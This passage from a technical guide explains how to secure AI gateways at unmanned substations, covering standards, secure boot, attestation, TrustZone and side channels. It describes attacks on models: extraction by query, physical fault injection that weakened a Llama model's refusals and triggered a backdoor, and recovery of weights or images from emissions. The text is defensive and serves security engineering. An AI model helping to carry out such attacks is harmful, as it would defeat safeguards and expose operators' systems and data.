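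One of the two use cases in the outline is predictive maintenance. A model analyses sensor data, predicts which equipment will fail and creates work orders. The organisation then updates the model based on which repairs were needed. The electricity company might use such a model for its transformers, with engineers and contractors sending it readings through an internal web service.

An attacker who steals a contractor's password could submit thousands of invented readings to the model, record its answers and use them to train a copy. This is model extraction, one of the privacy attacks in the taxonomy. The attacker could then use the copy to search for false readings that would hide a failing transformer.

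NIST maps the attack to control SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent information from leaking out and to test at set intervals whether it can. The moderate baseline includes the parent control, SC-7, which covers firewalls and similar barriers, but not SC-7(10). A company that implements only the baseline would probably let the attack through, because a firewall would not normally block queries from a valid account.

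NIST tailors the control with an explanation that extends it to information leaked through ordinary use of the model. NIST also advises testing whether an attacker can extract more by feeding in data. The organisation decides how often to test, depending on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is.

The company still has to turn this into something an assessor can check. It might require a test every quarter and after each retraining, with the testers given one contractor's account and allowed 50,000 queries. It should base the pass criterion on how many of the model's failure predictions the testers' copy reproduces, rather than on how often the two agree overall. If the model answers "healthy" for 98 per cent of readings, a worthless copy that always answers "healthy" agrees with it 98 per cent of the time.

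A daily limit of 200 queries per account would slow the attack, since making 50,000 queries would take 250 days with one account. An attacker with ten accounts would need 25 days, so the limit works only if someone also looks for accounts that behave alike.

None of this applies directly to a model inside a gateway. SC-7(10) relies on a boundary that the company controls, and a thief who takes the device also takes control of that boundary. The company would need other controls, starting with SC-28 to protect the stored weights. NIST lists SC-28 as a candidate for the overlay but has not yet tailored it.

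The assumption of a moderate baseline is a bigger problem. US agencies rate a system as high impact, the level above moderate, if its failure could cause loss of life. A gateway that can request that a breaker be opened would probably qualify, so its owner should start from the high baseline. NIST has said it may revise the assumption.

The choice of baseline also affects protection against thieves. SR-9, the SP 800-53 control for resisting and detecting tampering, is only in the high baseline. SI-7(9), the control for checking the boot process, is in none of the baselines. The January outline proposes neither for the overlay, so an edge developer has to know that they exist and add them.

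The gateway also needs more than one overlay because its vision model counts as predictive AI and its language model as generative AI. The breaker requests may bring it under the planned overlay for AI agents as well. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays, but so far it has outlined only the predictive one.

### Comparing the candidates

| Document | Scope | Force | Edge coverage | Maturity in December 2026 |
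|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's information security | Certifiable | Depends on the risks that the organisation includes | Established |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Certifiable | Little on hardware | First edition, 2023 |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Security outcomes for any organisation | Voluntary, no certificate | General | Established |
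| SP 800-53 | Controls for any information system | Auditable, mandatory for most US federal systems | Boot and tamper controls, but outside the moderate baseline | Established |
| EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Voluntary, with testable requirements | Nothing on boot, attestation or tampering | One year old |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats specific to AI | Guidance | Annex on federated learning | Two months old |
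| Cyber SI Profile | Framework outcomes for AI | Voluntary | General | Preliminary draft |
| COSIS overlays | SP 800-53 controls for AI | Optional | No edge use case yet | Outline |

Adopting all eight would be a mistake, because they overlap heavily. Nearly all of them require an organisation to have an inventory of its systems, for example. The organisation should keep one inventory and note which requirements it satisfies, instead of writing a new one for each auditor. The bodies behind the documents recognise the overlap, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that it has joined NIST, OWASP and others in a forum called MOSAIC to coordinate their work on AI security.

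A sensible rule is to choose one document for each job the organisation has to do, and to use drafts only for ideas. The right combination depends mostly on who will ask for proof of compliance.

### A small firm

A 12-person firm might write the gateways' vision software and package it with another company's language model. It should use EN 304 223 as its list of requirements and the OWASP AI Exchange for instructions on meeting them. Both are free, and the standard's 72 provisions fit on a few pages.

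The Exchange advises recording responsibilities separately for each component, which suits this firm. The firm has to check where the ready-made language model's file came from, isolate the model and keep it patched. For the vision model it trained itself, the firm is also responsible for the training data, the training process and the decision to release.

The main argument against this combination is that a large utility may ask for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and its purchasing department won't accept a self-assessment against an ETSI standard instead. Certification would also force the firm to fix dull but dangerous weaknesses, such as accounts that still work after employees have left. But it takes months of staff time and shows little about whether the model withstands attack. Unless the firm already knows that its customers will insist on certification, it should wait until a contract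 is large enough to pay for it. Until then, an outside test of the product is a better use of the money.

### A supplier to a US agency

A company that runs gateways for a federal agency has less choice, since the agency will normally set the SP 800-53 baseline. The company should ask early which impact level applies, then add the boot and tamper controls if the baseline lacks them and check the January outline for AI risks that the baseline misses. NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like, so the company loses little if the text changes before 2027. It can use the Cybersecurity Framework to summarise the result for managers.

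The drawback is the volume of work, because the moderate baseline contains nearly 300 controls and additions, many of which NIST wrote for offices and servers. A supplier can spend most of its budget explaining how a camera gateway meets controls designed for staff computers, and have too little left to test whether anyone can extract the weights. EN 304 223 would be quicker to apply and covers models in more detail. It can't replace the baseline if the contract requires it, but the supplier can use EN 304 223 as a checklist for the AI components and file the evidence under the matching SP 800-53 controls.

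### A European manufacturer

A European company that makes the gateways has to satisfy buyers in many countries, so recognised certificates are worth more to it. It should certify its development and update operations to ISO/IEC 27001, apply EN 304 223 to the models and add a device standard for the hardware. Its engineers can use ISO/IEC 27090 as a reference when they analyse threats. ISO/IEC 42001 is worth the extra audit if the company sells many AI products or customers ask how it manages risks beyond security.

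The controls the manufacturer builds now are likely to remain useful after the European standards committee CEN finishes *prEN 18282*, a separate standard it is drafting for high-risk AI systems, even if the company has to present the evidence differently. The draft deals with poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples, which the company has to address anyway, and the OWASP AI Exchange contributed to both this draft and ISO/IEC 27090. Waiting for the final version might save the company from redoing part of its work, but it would mean selling gateways in the meantime that nobody has checked against any AI security requirements.

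## Securing the device and proving its state

EN 304 223 has no provisions on secure boot, attestation or tampering, so the electricity company has to specify these controls itself. Secure boot and attestation are conventional controls, but for AI they also have to check components such as the model's weights and the accelerator's driver.

### Secure boot

When a gateway powers up, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a small program that the chip maker built into the silicon and that nobody can change. Each program then checks the next one before starting it. On a gateway built around a Jetson, NVIDIA's range of computer boards for edge AI, a complete chain has four steps:

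1. The boot ROM checks the signature on the bootloader, which loads the operating system. The key for this check sits in fuses, bits on the chip that can change from 0 to 1 but never back.
2. The bootloader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its start-up files.
3. The kernel checks the partition that holds the system's programs. A Linux feature called dm-verity compares each block with a signed set of hashes as the kernel reads it.
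4. The system starts the inference program from that partition, and the program checks the weights, the detection threshold and the alert rules before loading them.

A device maker can easily leave the boot chain only partly secured. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide, the part of the chain anchored in the fuses ends at the bootloader, which uses separate keys to check what follows. If a maker burns the fuses but leaves the bootloader's checks off, an attacker can still replace the kernel. Texas Instruments' *Secure Boot* guide, for another family of chips, lists further settings to fix before shipping, including fallback boot modes, developer options and an administrator account without a password.

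A valid signature also doesn't show that the signed code is free of flaws. In May 2026 the security firm ONEKEY found a flaw in a start-up script that NVIDIA supplies for the Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor. Kaiser explains in *Security Advisory* that an attacker with physical access could use it to take full control during start-up and obtain the key to the encrypted disk, even with secure boot on. In March, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) had already recorded the same type of flaw in the same products.

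NVIDIA fixed the script in versions 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1 of its software, but the 38 series had no fix when ONEKEY published its advisory in September. Kaiser advises operators who can't patch to set a password on the boot menu and reduce the menu's waiting time to zero. Those who expect skilled attackers should also burn their own key into the fuses instead of relying on NVIDIA's default.

### Measured boot

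Measured boot keeps a record of what the device started. Before one program starts the next, it calculates the next program's hash, called a measurement, and adds it to a register that software cannot overwrite. The register usually belongs to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component for storing keys and measurements. The TPM accepts only one kind of change:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

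H is a hash function such as SHA-256, applied to the two values joined together. The register returns to zero only when the device restarts. On a gateway it would develop like this:

| Stage | Measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | None | R0 = 0 |
| Bootloader | m1 = H(bootloader) | R1 = H(R0, m1) |
| Kernel | m2 = H(kernel) | R2 = H(R1, m2) |
| Inference program | m3 = H(program) | R3 = H(R2, m3) |
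| Weights and alert rules | m4 = H(files) | R4 = H(R3, m4) |

If an attacker replaces the kernel, the bootloader measures the replacement, so the register holds some value X instead of R2. The attacker's kernel can then add any false measurements, but to hide the change it would need a measurement y for which H(X, y) = R3. A modern hash function makes finding one infeasible. The device also keeps a log of the individual measurements, so a remote server can repeat the calculation and see which file differed.

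A TPM relies on the boot software to take measurements and report them accurately, so the first program that measures must be one that nobody can change. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* guide explains that the early boot stages on a Jetson write their measurements to a log until the TPM is ready. Secure boot therefore has to guarantee that those stages are genuine. The company should also check where measurement ends, because if it ends at the kernel, an attacker can swap the model's weights without changing the TPM's register.

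### Where the keys live

To sign its measurements, a gateway needs a private key that nobody can copy. A TPM can hold this key. The TPM can be a separate chip or a firmware TPM, which is a program that runs inside the main processor's TEE. NVIDIA introduced a firmware TPM for Jetson boards in version 6.1 of its JetPack software, so these boards don't need an extra chip for attestation.

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip like the one in a bank card. It stores keys and signs with them, but usually has no registers for boot measurements, so other software has to supply those measurements.

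Devices too small for a TPM can use DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which derives a key from the device's software and a unique secret in the chip. Only the boot ROM can read this secret. At start-up, it combines the secret with a hash of the first program to calculate a new secret, passes the new secret to that program and blocks access to the original until the next restart. Later stages repeat the calculation for the programs they load. Altered software therefore gets a different key and can't sign as the original. A legitimate update also changes the key, so the server needs a way to link the new key to the same device. Makers usually have an early boot stage, which updates don't change, issue a certificate for the new key.

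Every gateway should have its own key. If all 2,000 shared one, a thief who extracted it could impersonate the whole fleet. It's best to create the key inside the device, because the factory then has no private key to leak. The factory still has to record the right public key, or an attacker could enrol a fake gateway.

### Remote attestation

The standard vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *RFC 9334*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The *attester* is the device that produces evidence about itself, here the gateway. The *verifier* is the server that judges the evidence, and the *relying party* is the system that acts on the verdict. One of the RFC's examples is hazardous equipment that accepts commands only from devices that pass, which would suit the breaker requests well. An exchange takes four steps:

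1. The verifier sends the gateway a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
2. The gateway's TPM signs the nonce together with the register values.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the registers with reference values, the values that approved software would produce.
4. The verifier signs a result, and the substation controller uses it to decide whether to accept breaker requests from that gateway.

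Without the nonce, an attacker could record a healthy gateway's evidence and replay it after installing other software. The IETF's draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026) allows either the verifier or the relying party to check the nonce when a device applies for a certificate. If each assumes that the other has checked it, the replayed evidence will be accepted.

The company has to load new reference values before an update goes out, or every updated gateway will fail the check. Once the rollout ends, it has to remove the old values, or an attacker can keep a gateway on a vulnerable version that still passes. The verifier should also have a list of the company's own gateways, because Birkholz and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's endorsement alone doesn't show that a device belongs on a particular network. A stolen gateway with its original software passes attestation until the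 company takes it off the list.

Some gateways contain more than one computer. If the accelerator is inside the camera module, the main board's registers may not include measurements of it. In the RFC's approach, each component produces evidence, and one of them collects it and sends it on. A simpler option, if the module allows it, is for the main board to measure the module's firmware and weights and then load them at every start.

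### Limits of attestation

A gateway with the flawed NVIDIA script would have passed attestation because the script was genuine. After ONEKEY's announcement, the company could still have used attestation to list every connected gateway with an affected version.

The method also cannot detect flaws in the model. As Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* points out, a clean runtime can still execute a poisoned file. A matching hash of the weights shows only that the gateway has the copy the company approved. The company must decide separately whether a model should be approved and whether to release it to a given device at all.

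A less obvious problem is that recent evidence can contain old measurements. A nonce proves that the TPM signed the evidence recently, but the measurements may date from a restart six months ago, and an attacker who broke in through a software flaw last week would have left them unchanged. Asking for evidence every hour instead of every day does not solve this. Restarting each gateway weekly removes malware that exists only in memory and forces new measurements, though it interrupts camera coverage for a minute or two. To update the measurements more often than that, the gateway has to re-measure its programs and weights while it is running.

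### Isolation, drivers and direct memory access

Isolation limits what an attacker gains from taking over one program. The simplest form is to run each program as a separate process under its own account. The language model's process can then read work orders but not change the detection threshold, and only a third process holds the credentials for breaker requests. But all the processes share a kernel, so a flaw in it can defeat the separation.

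A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, a smaller program beneath it, controls which memory and devices each machine can use. R Street Institute recommends running AI models in virtual machines because this restricts them to approved inputs and outputs and makes changes easier to detect. NVIDIA uses a hypervisor in its DRIVE platform for cars. Virtual machines take extra engineering time and memory, and a cheap gateway may not have enough memory. For the example fleet, separate processes are a reasonable minimum, and a separate virtual machine for the breaker software is justified if the company keeps that function.

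The accelerator's driver typically runs inside the kernel and handles complicated requests from less trusted programs, so one bug can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The accelerator also uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor, so a compromised accelerator could read another program's keys even if the kernel's rules forbid it. Microsoft counts both drivers and DMA as part of what the owner must trust.

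The main defence is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts each device to the memory assigned to it. Many boards have one, but the maker has to turn it on and keep the assigned memory areas small. The boot measurements and patching schedule should also cover the driver and the accelerator's firmware. If virtual machines share the accelerator, the company should ask the supplier how the hardware separates their data, since the hypervisor may not control that separation.

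### Debug ports and stored data

Engineers use debug ports to inspect a device during development. An open port on a finished product can give a thief the same access, so the maker should disable it permanently, preferably with a fuse. Software locks are weaker. Plaskett and Hudson (2025), in *Technical Advisory*, describe how they bypassed one on the unit that connects Tesla cars to the mobile network and gained full control of it. A fuse also locks out repair staff, so some chips instead open the port only for a signed certificate that names one device.

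Encrypting the gateway's storage protects the data if a thief removes the drive. It protects less if the thief takes the whole gateway, because an unstaffed device has to unlock its own drive at every start. A TPM can release the key only when its registers hold approved values, so the drive stays locked if someone boots different software. This check would not necessarily have stopped the attack on NVIDIA's script, which took place inside approved software.

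### Signed updates

A gateway should check an update's signature before installing it, but old versions have valid signatures too. At a hacking contest in January 2025, researchers from the security firm Synacktiv took over Tesla's home charger by getting it to install old firmware with a known weakness, as Berard (2025) recounts in *Exploiting the Tesla Wall connector from its charge port connector*. Tesla responded by blocking downgrades, according to VicOne's *2025 Pwn2Own Automotive漏洞解析*.

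Rollback protection works by storing a minimum version number in fuses or in a TPM counter that can only increase. The boot software refuses anything lower. This conflicts with the need to recover from a bad update, so the order of events matters. The gateway should have two bootable copies of its software, and an update should proceed as follows:

1. The gateway writes the new version over the inactive copy and checks its signature.
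2. It restarts into the new version on trial.
3. The new version has to pass a health check, for example by contacting the control room and detecting a person in a stored test image.
4. If the check fails three times, the bootloader returns to the old copy.
5. If the check succeeds, the gateway raises the minimum version number.

Raising the number before the health check would leave a broken gateway with no version it could start. If 0.5 per cent of updates failed, the company would have to send technicians to 10 sites unless the second copy worked. The company has to buy storage for the second copy at the outset, mostly to hold the language model.

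### Physical attacks on edge AI boards

All these controls depend on the processor executing its instructions correctly. Fault injection can disrupt this, for instance by using a brief drop in voltage or an electromagnetic pulse to make the chip skip a check or corrupt data.

The best-known case in AI is Tesla's Autopilot computer. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed that they could take full control of it with a voltage glitch. They could extract code, user data and a unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers, according to the Chaos Computer Club's abstract of the talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*. Notebookcheck reported that the tools cost about 600 euros.

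The same team later attacked the next generation, Hardware 4, and found no new defences against glitching. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report in *Glitching AP4* that 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded on the one chip they measured, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts a second, that is a success about every six seconds. A forced ten-second pause between attempts would have raised the average to only 34 minutes. The secrets they could extract included the key that protects the driving model's weights. The chip's root keys seemed safe, because the cryptographic hardware used them without placing them in ordinary memory.

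Newer attacks target the model after a successful secure boot. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) aimed electromagnetic pulses at two current boards, the Jetson Orin Nano and the AGX Thor. They assumed that the device booted only authenticated software, protected its weights on disk and had closed debug ports. After a single pulse on the Thor while a small Llama language model was loading, the model refused between 23 and 35 in 100 harmful requests, down from 98. The change lasted until the model was reloaded, and the model's general knowledge score fell by only about one percentage point.

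On the Orin Nano, the team tested a model that controls a robot arm. They sent a pulse during each of 163 model loads and corrupted the weights in 17 per cent of the loads. About a third of the corrupted copies produced erratic movement plans, while most of the others produced invalid numbers that the software could detect. In another test, they sent a pulse during inference and the arm lunged towards a person's hand. The files on disk never changed, so a measurement of those files would still have matched the expected value. Both boards encrypt their memory by default but don't check its integrity.

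These are laboratory results on developer kits, and the attacker had to remove the heatsink or enclosure. For the attack on the language models, the team could choose its target using its own copy of the weights, which a thief trying to steal a secret model wouldn't have. But equipment costing under $1,000 also caused faults on the Orin Nano, so cost is a weak defence. Other hardware has similar problems. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment on an Intel accelerator stick in which 21 per cent of injections caused errors. The paper's own attack, on a microcontroller, used the fault as the trigger for a backdoor. Tests that look for a suspicious pattern in the input would not normally find such a backdoor, because the input contains none.

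Horvath and colleagues suggest several defences, each with gaps:

- **Hashing the weights in memory at intervals.** If a gateway hashes 500 megabytes a second, a 5-megabyte vision model takes 10 milliseconds and a 1-gigabyte language model takes two seconds. The expected hash must match the form the weights have in memory, which can differ from the file if the software quantises them while loading. This catches lasting damage but not a fault that affects one inference.
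- **Doing important work twice.** The gateway could run the model again before requesting a breaker and compare the answers. This catches many momentary faults, but two copies made from the same corrupted weights will agree.
- **Error-correcting memory.** It repairs single flipped bits, but a strong pulse can flip too many at once.
- **Shielding and glitch sensors.** These have to be part of the hardware design, so the company can only ask for them when it buys.

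The company should fit each gateway with a switch that detects when someone opens the case, cuts power to the accelerator and erases the device's keys. The switch needs a battery to work while the mains is off, and repair staff need a way to restore the keys.

### Choosing a root of trust

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection for attestation keys. Minimal protection relies on measures such as the operating system's separation of programs, moderate protection uses a TEE, and high protection uses hardware that resists physical attack. The choice depends on who is likely to attack and what they would gain from capturing one device.

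| Root | Extra hardware | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | None | Low-value devices in locked rooms | Anyone with administrator rights can copy the key |
| Firmware TPM | None, if the processor supports it | Remote attackers | A flaw or fault in the main processor can expose the key |
| Separate TPM | One chip | Remote attackers and thieves with modest equipment | A thief may tap the link to the processor unless the software encrypts the traffic |
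| Secure element | One chip and more integration work | Skilled thieves who want the keys | Usually no boot registers |

A gateway at an unstaffed substation needs boot measurements and some resistance to theft, so a separate TPM with an encrypted link is a sensible choice. If the TPM adds $5 to each gateway, the fleet of 2,000 costs $10,000 more, which is little compared with the cost of visiting every site. The company could save that money if its gateways were in guarded buildings.

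A chip's price is a poor guide to its security. The RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about $1, has glitch detection and memory that can be written only once, but a public bug bounty produced several successful physical attacks, as nebelwelt describes in *39c3*. These attacks don't make the chip a bad buy, since many more expensive chips have never had such public testing. A stronger key store also doesn't protect the main processor, and Horvath and colleagues never needed to extract a key.

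### When a device cannot be patched or cannot attest

Some flaws cannot be fixed in software. In December 2025, Katze showed in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* that a flaw in the boot ROM of every Tegra X2, an older NVIDIA chip, gave an attacker the highest level of control. The attack also worked on earlier versions of Tesla's Autopilot computer. It requires access to the USB port, according to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026).

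If the gateways used this chip, the company should block the port, revoke their permission to request breakers and move them to a network segment from which they can only send alerts. It should then replace them, starting at the sites that are easiest to enter. Until then, it can't rely on attestation from any gateway that a stranger may have touched, because the flaw lies beneath everything that attestation depends on.

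The end of support creates the same situation more slowly. NVIDIA plans to offer its commercial Orin modules until early 2032. If the company installs a gateway in 2026 and uses it for ten years, the gateway would outlast that date by about four years, so the purchase contract should specify how long security patches will continue.

Disconnected gateways need a different rule, because a loss of contact doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Birkholz and colleagues allow a device to save its boot measurements until the network returns, and to keep a signed attestation result with an expiry time. Microsoft similarly treats access to sensitive assets as a lease that the device must renew, and advises that disconnected devices check themselves locally or postpone risky operations.

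The company might make each result valid for 24 hours. A gateway that loses its connection could show the stored result to the substation controller and keep requesting breaker operations until the result expires. After that, the gateway would still detect people and sound the siren, but the controller would refuse its breaker requests. The controller must check the expiry time against its own clock, or an attacker could make an expired result appear valid by setting back the gateway's clock. A seven-day limit would cause fewer interruptions at sites with poor reception, but it would give someone who tampered with a gateway up to a week to misuse it.

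A gateway that connects but fails attestation should immediately lose its permission to operate breakers. The control room should still display its alerts, marked as unverified, until a technician has inspected the gateway, because a person it reports inside the fence may really be there.

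## Keeping models and data confidential on the device

Attestation can show which weights a gateway has loaded, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying them. Secrecy needs separate measures, which cost money, use memory and reduce speed, so the electricity company should first work out whether it has anything worth keeping secret.

If the gateways' language model is one that anybody can download, a thief gains nothing by copying it. The company still has to prevent attackers from altering it, but signatures do that without encryption. But if the company has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on ten years of its own work orders, the new weights are private and may reveal some of that data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) lists inferring sensitive data among the uses of a stolen model. The vision model, which the company trained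 on its own footage, is also worth protecting because a stolen copy would make the other gateways easier to fool.

The company can use its expected loss from theft to set a rough budget for protecting the vision model. If replacing the model would cost $150,000 and the company estimates a 20 per cent chance of theft during the gateways' life, the expected loss is $30,000, or $15 per gateway. That would pay for a TPM and some engineering time, but not for a more expensive processor. The estimate leaves out the harm from attacks that a stolen copy makes easier, so the company could reasonably spend somewhat more.

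Camera images and crews' messages must stay confidential even if the model is public. The simplest way to protect them is to store less of them. If a gateway deletes footage after a day instead of a month, its theft exposes only one day of images.

### Encrypting the stored weights

The update server can encrypt the weights once with a random model key, then encrypt that small key separately for each gateway. All 2,000 gateways download the same large file, but each needs its own device key to open it. The device key should stay in the TPM or the TEE.

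Per-device keys only partly limit the damage from a theft. A thief who extracts one gateway's key can't use it to read another gateway's footage. The thief also can't open next year's model if the company stops encrypting new model keys for the stolen device. But the stolen key still exposes the current model, and because every gateway has the same weights, the other gateways' keys can no longer keep it confidential.

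Encrypting the model file also fails to protect the weights once the model is running. The processor can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the inference program decrypts them first, and anyone who controls the operating system can then copy them from memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of phone apps with built-in models, which found that most of the apps didn't protect their models at all. The others encrypted only the files, so attackers could still take the weights from memory.

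### Arm TrustZone

TrustZone is the TEE built into many phones and small boards with Arm processors. It divides the chip into a normal world, where Linux or Android and the usual programs run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. A monitor program with the highest privileges switches the processor between the two.

The separation depends on hardware. One controller marks up to eight blocks of memory as secure and rejects attempts to read them from the normal world. Each block must be contiguous. Another controller assigns each peripheral, such as an accelerator, to one of the two worlds. An attacker who takes over Linux therefore can't read secure memory, either directly or through a peripheral assigned to the normal world.

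Running a language model in TrustZone's secure world can protect its decrypted weights. But the model needs a lot of memory and computing power, and the usual software for TrustZone suits small programs that need little of either.

### How TZ-LLM runs a language model in TrustZone

TZ-LLM is a prototype that Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented at the EuroSys conference in April 2026. They had to solve two problems.

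One problem was memory. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, takes up about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Permanently reserving that much secure memory would leave a phone short of memory for everything else. In a naive design, allocating it only when a user asks a question added 11.6 seconds to the time to first token, which is the wait before the first word or part of a word appears. Setting up the inference software took 2.3 seconds, clearing a continuous block of memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and decryption took 0.9 seconds. Reading the file from storage took most of the rest.

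The other problem was the accelerator, which usually belongs to the normal world. Without it, the board needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The accelerator made this stage 12.5 times faster. Giving each world a complete driver would have added an estimated 60,000 lines of code to the part of the system that has to be trustworthy, and every handover would have taken 32 milliseconds.

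Their solution to the memory problem, *pipelined restoration*, relies on the fact that a language model uses its layers in a fixed order:

1. The system claims memory for the first layer, reads in the encrypted weights, marks the memory as secure and decrypts them.
2. While the accelerator works on that layer, the system prepares the next ones in the same way.
3. After the answer, the system gives memory back as other programs need it, starting with the last layer. The remaining block therefore stays continuous.
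4. The next question can start immediately on any early layers still in memory.

Wang and colleagues split the accelerator's driver in two. The full version stays in Linux, where it manages power and schedules jobs. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the secure world and only starts the model's own jobs and receives the results. Before each job, it blocks Linux from the accelerator's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish and only then gives the accelerator access to secure memory. This order prevents a job that Linux started earlier from copying the weights. The secure driver also numbers its jobs and checks the numbers, so a compromised Linux can't repeat or reorder them.

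The team tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with a Rockchip RK3588 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. They ran four models with 1.1 to 8 billion 8-bit weights on chat, summarising and phone-automation tasks. Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from storage, TZ-LLM increased the time to first token by 5.2 to 28.3 per cent on average and slowed answer generation by 1.3 to 4.9 per cent. Compared with the naive design, it cut the time to first token by 76.1 to 90.9 per cent.

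TZ-LLM's measured overhead depends on the baseline. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it was 2.5 to 3.7 times slower to start on short chats, but only 8.1 to 21.2 per cent slower on the other two tasks, which have longer prompts. This baseline is the relevant one for a substation gateway, which uses the same two models all day and would normally keep them loaded.

For the same reason, a gateway may not need the more complicated half of the design. If its language model takes up 1 gigabyte and the board has 8, the maker can reserve secure memory permanently and avoid the slow start. The split driver would still be useful, because the vision model needs the accelerator too. Wang and colleagues ran a language model alongside either YOLOv5, a common object detector, or an image classifier. Sharing the accelerator across the two worlds slowed the vision models by at most 3.8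 per cent more than sharing it within Linux.

The company can't simply install TZ-LLM on a finished gateway. The prototype runs on the open-source operating system OpenHarmony and requires changes to Linux, to the secure operating system and to the accelerator's driver. The changes to Linux and the secure operating system total fewer than 500 lines, but only the gateway's maker is likely to have the access and signing keys to make them.

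### What TZ-LLM does not protect against

Wang and colleagues designed the system to stop an attacker who controls Linux, its applications or other programs in the secure world. Their threat model excludes physical attacks that expose the memory's contents, side-channel attacks, attacks on the cryptography and attempts to stop the model from working. They also assume that the secure operating system, the monitor and the accelerator's hardware are sound.

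The exclusion of physical attacks matters most at a substation. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so a thief who can read the memory chips may recover the weights even though Linux can't reach them. TZ-LLM would protect the model in a phone from an owner who has broken into the operating system, but a gateway at an unstaffed site needs a processor that also encrypts memory. An attacker who controls Linux can also see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long the jobs take, which may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

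User data get less protection than the weights. A program in the normal world passes the question to the model and receives the answer, so an attacker who controls Linux can read both. The attacker can also read camera images, unless the maker assigns the camera to the secure world. The attacker could also imitate the model by querying it repeatedly, or forge a breaker request without using the model.

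### Splitting a model between the TEE and the accelerator

Earlier designs that ran a whole model in the trusted execution environment (TEE) mostly used the CPU and were slow. A common alternative is to split the model, running the most sensitive calculations in the TEE and the rest on an accelerator outside it. Some of these designs disguise the weights that leave the TEE.

According to Wang and colleagues, most of the disguises don't work with quantised models, which small devices need, and an attacker with a public model similar to the private one can sometimes defeat them. TEESlice, a more recent design, avoids this attack by training the model so that only weights with nothing private in them go to the accelerator. But the developer has to modify the model, and part of it still runs where an attacker can interfere. Moving data back and forth also takes time.

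Splitting the model looks most attractive when the private part is small, as when a company has fine-tuned a public language model. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The company could keep only the new weights in the TEE, but it would also have to hide the intermediate results. An attacker who knows a layer's public weights and sees its inputs and outputs can subtract the public weights' contribution to get the private weights' contribution. By doing this for enough inputs, the attacker can work out the private weights' combined effect.

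A gateway maker that can change the accelerator's driver should therefore prefer to run the whole model in the secure world. If the accelerator can't be used in the secure world, splitting the model is a reasonable second choice, provided that someone has tested how much the part outside it reveals.

### Recovering models and images from a chip's emissions

Side-channel attacks can also expose a model, because a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Neither file encryption nor TrustZone prevents these attacks.

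In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used emissions to recover the architecture of models (the type, size and settings of each layer) on a Google Edge TPU, a small accelerator. They recovered the architectures of 18 vision models with an average accuracy of 99.91 per cent. In one of the few errors, they identified a layer with 965 nodes as having 963. The attack does not recover the models' weights.

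The attack takes about three hours per layer, so a model with 63 layers would need about eight days. It requires physical access and the ability to run other models on the device for comparison. Secure boot should prevent an attacker from running other models on a finished gateway, although the attacker might use an unlocked board of the same type. Knowing the architecture saves a thief work, but many products use published architectures, and most of a model's value is in its weights.

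Recovering weights is harder, but Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) did so on a Jetson Orin Nano in *Kraken*. They used a probe close to the chip to extract all 288 weights in the first layer of a small vision network. This typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, while earlier work had needed millions. The gateways' vision model has about 5 million weights, over 17,000 times as many, and *Kraken* says that extracting every layer of a model remains difficult. The researchers also chose the network's inputs to simplify the calculation, a method that doesn't work in the same way on language models.

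A private fine-tune may be easier to steal. If the original model is public and the developer used LoRA, an attacker needs only the small set of additional weights, so the model's total size may not protect the fine-tune.

Horvath and colleagues also tried to measure emissions from a distance. They placed an antenna 100 centimetres from a desktop graphics card running a small Llama model, with a sheet of glass in between, and tried to recover three weights. For each, they assumed they already knew the seven neighbouring weights, which left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They call this a proof of concept that is not yet practical, and say metal shielding would stop leakage at that distance. An operator with a limited budget can ignore this attack for now and concentrate on preventing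 people from opening the case.

The data can leak as well. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from the emissions of an Edge TPU as it processed them. A hospital that uses a public model for medical scans may have no reason to hide the weights, but to protect the scans it still has to stop strangers from placing a probe on the device.

### Testing for leakage

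Engineers can test a chip for leakage before an attacker does. In the standard test, they record its emissions during many inferences, some with one fixed input and the others with random inputs. Each recording is a trace. At every moment of the inference, they compare the two sets:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

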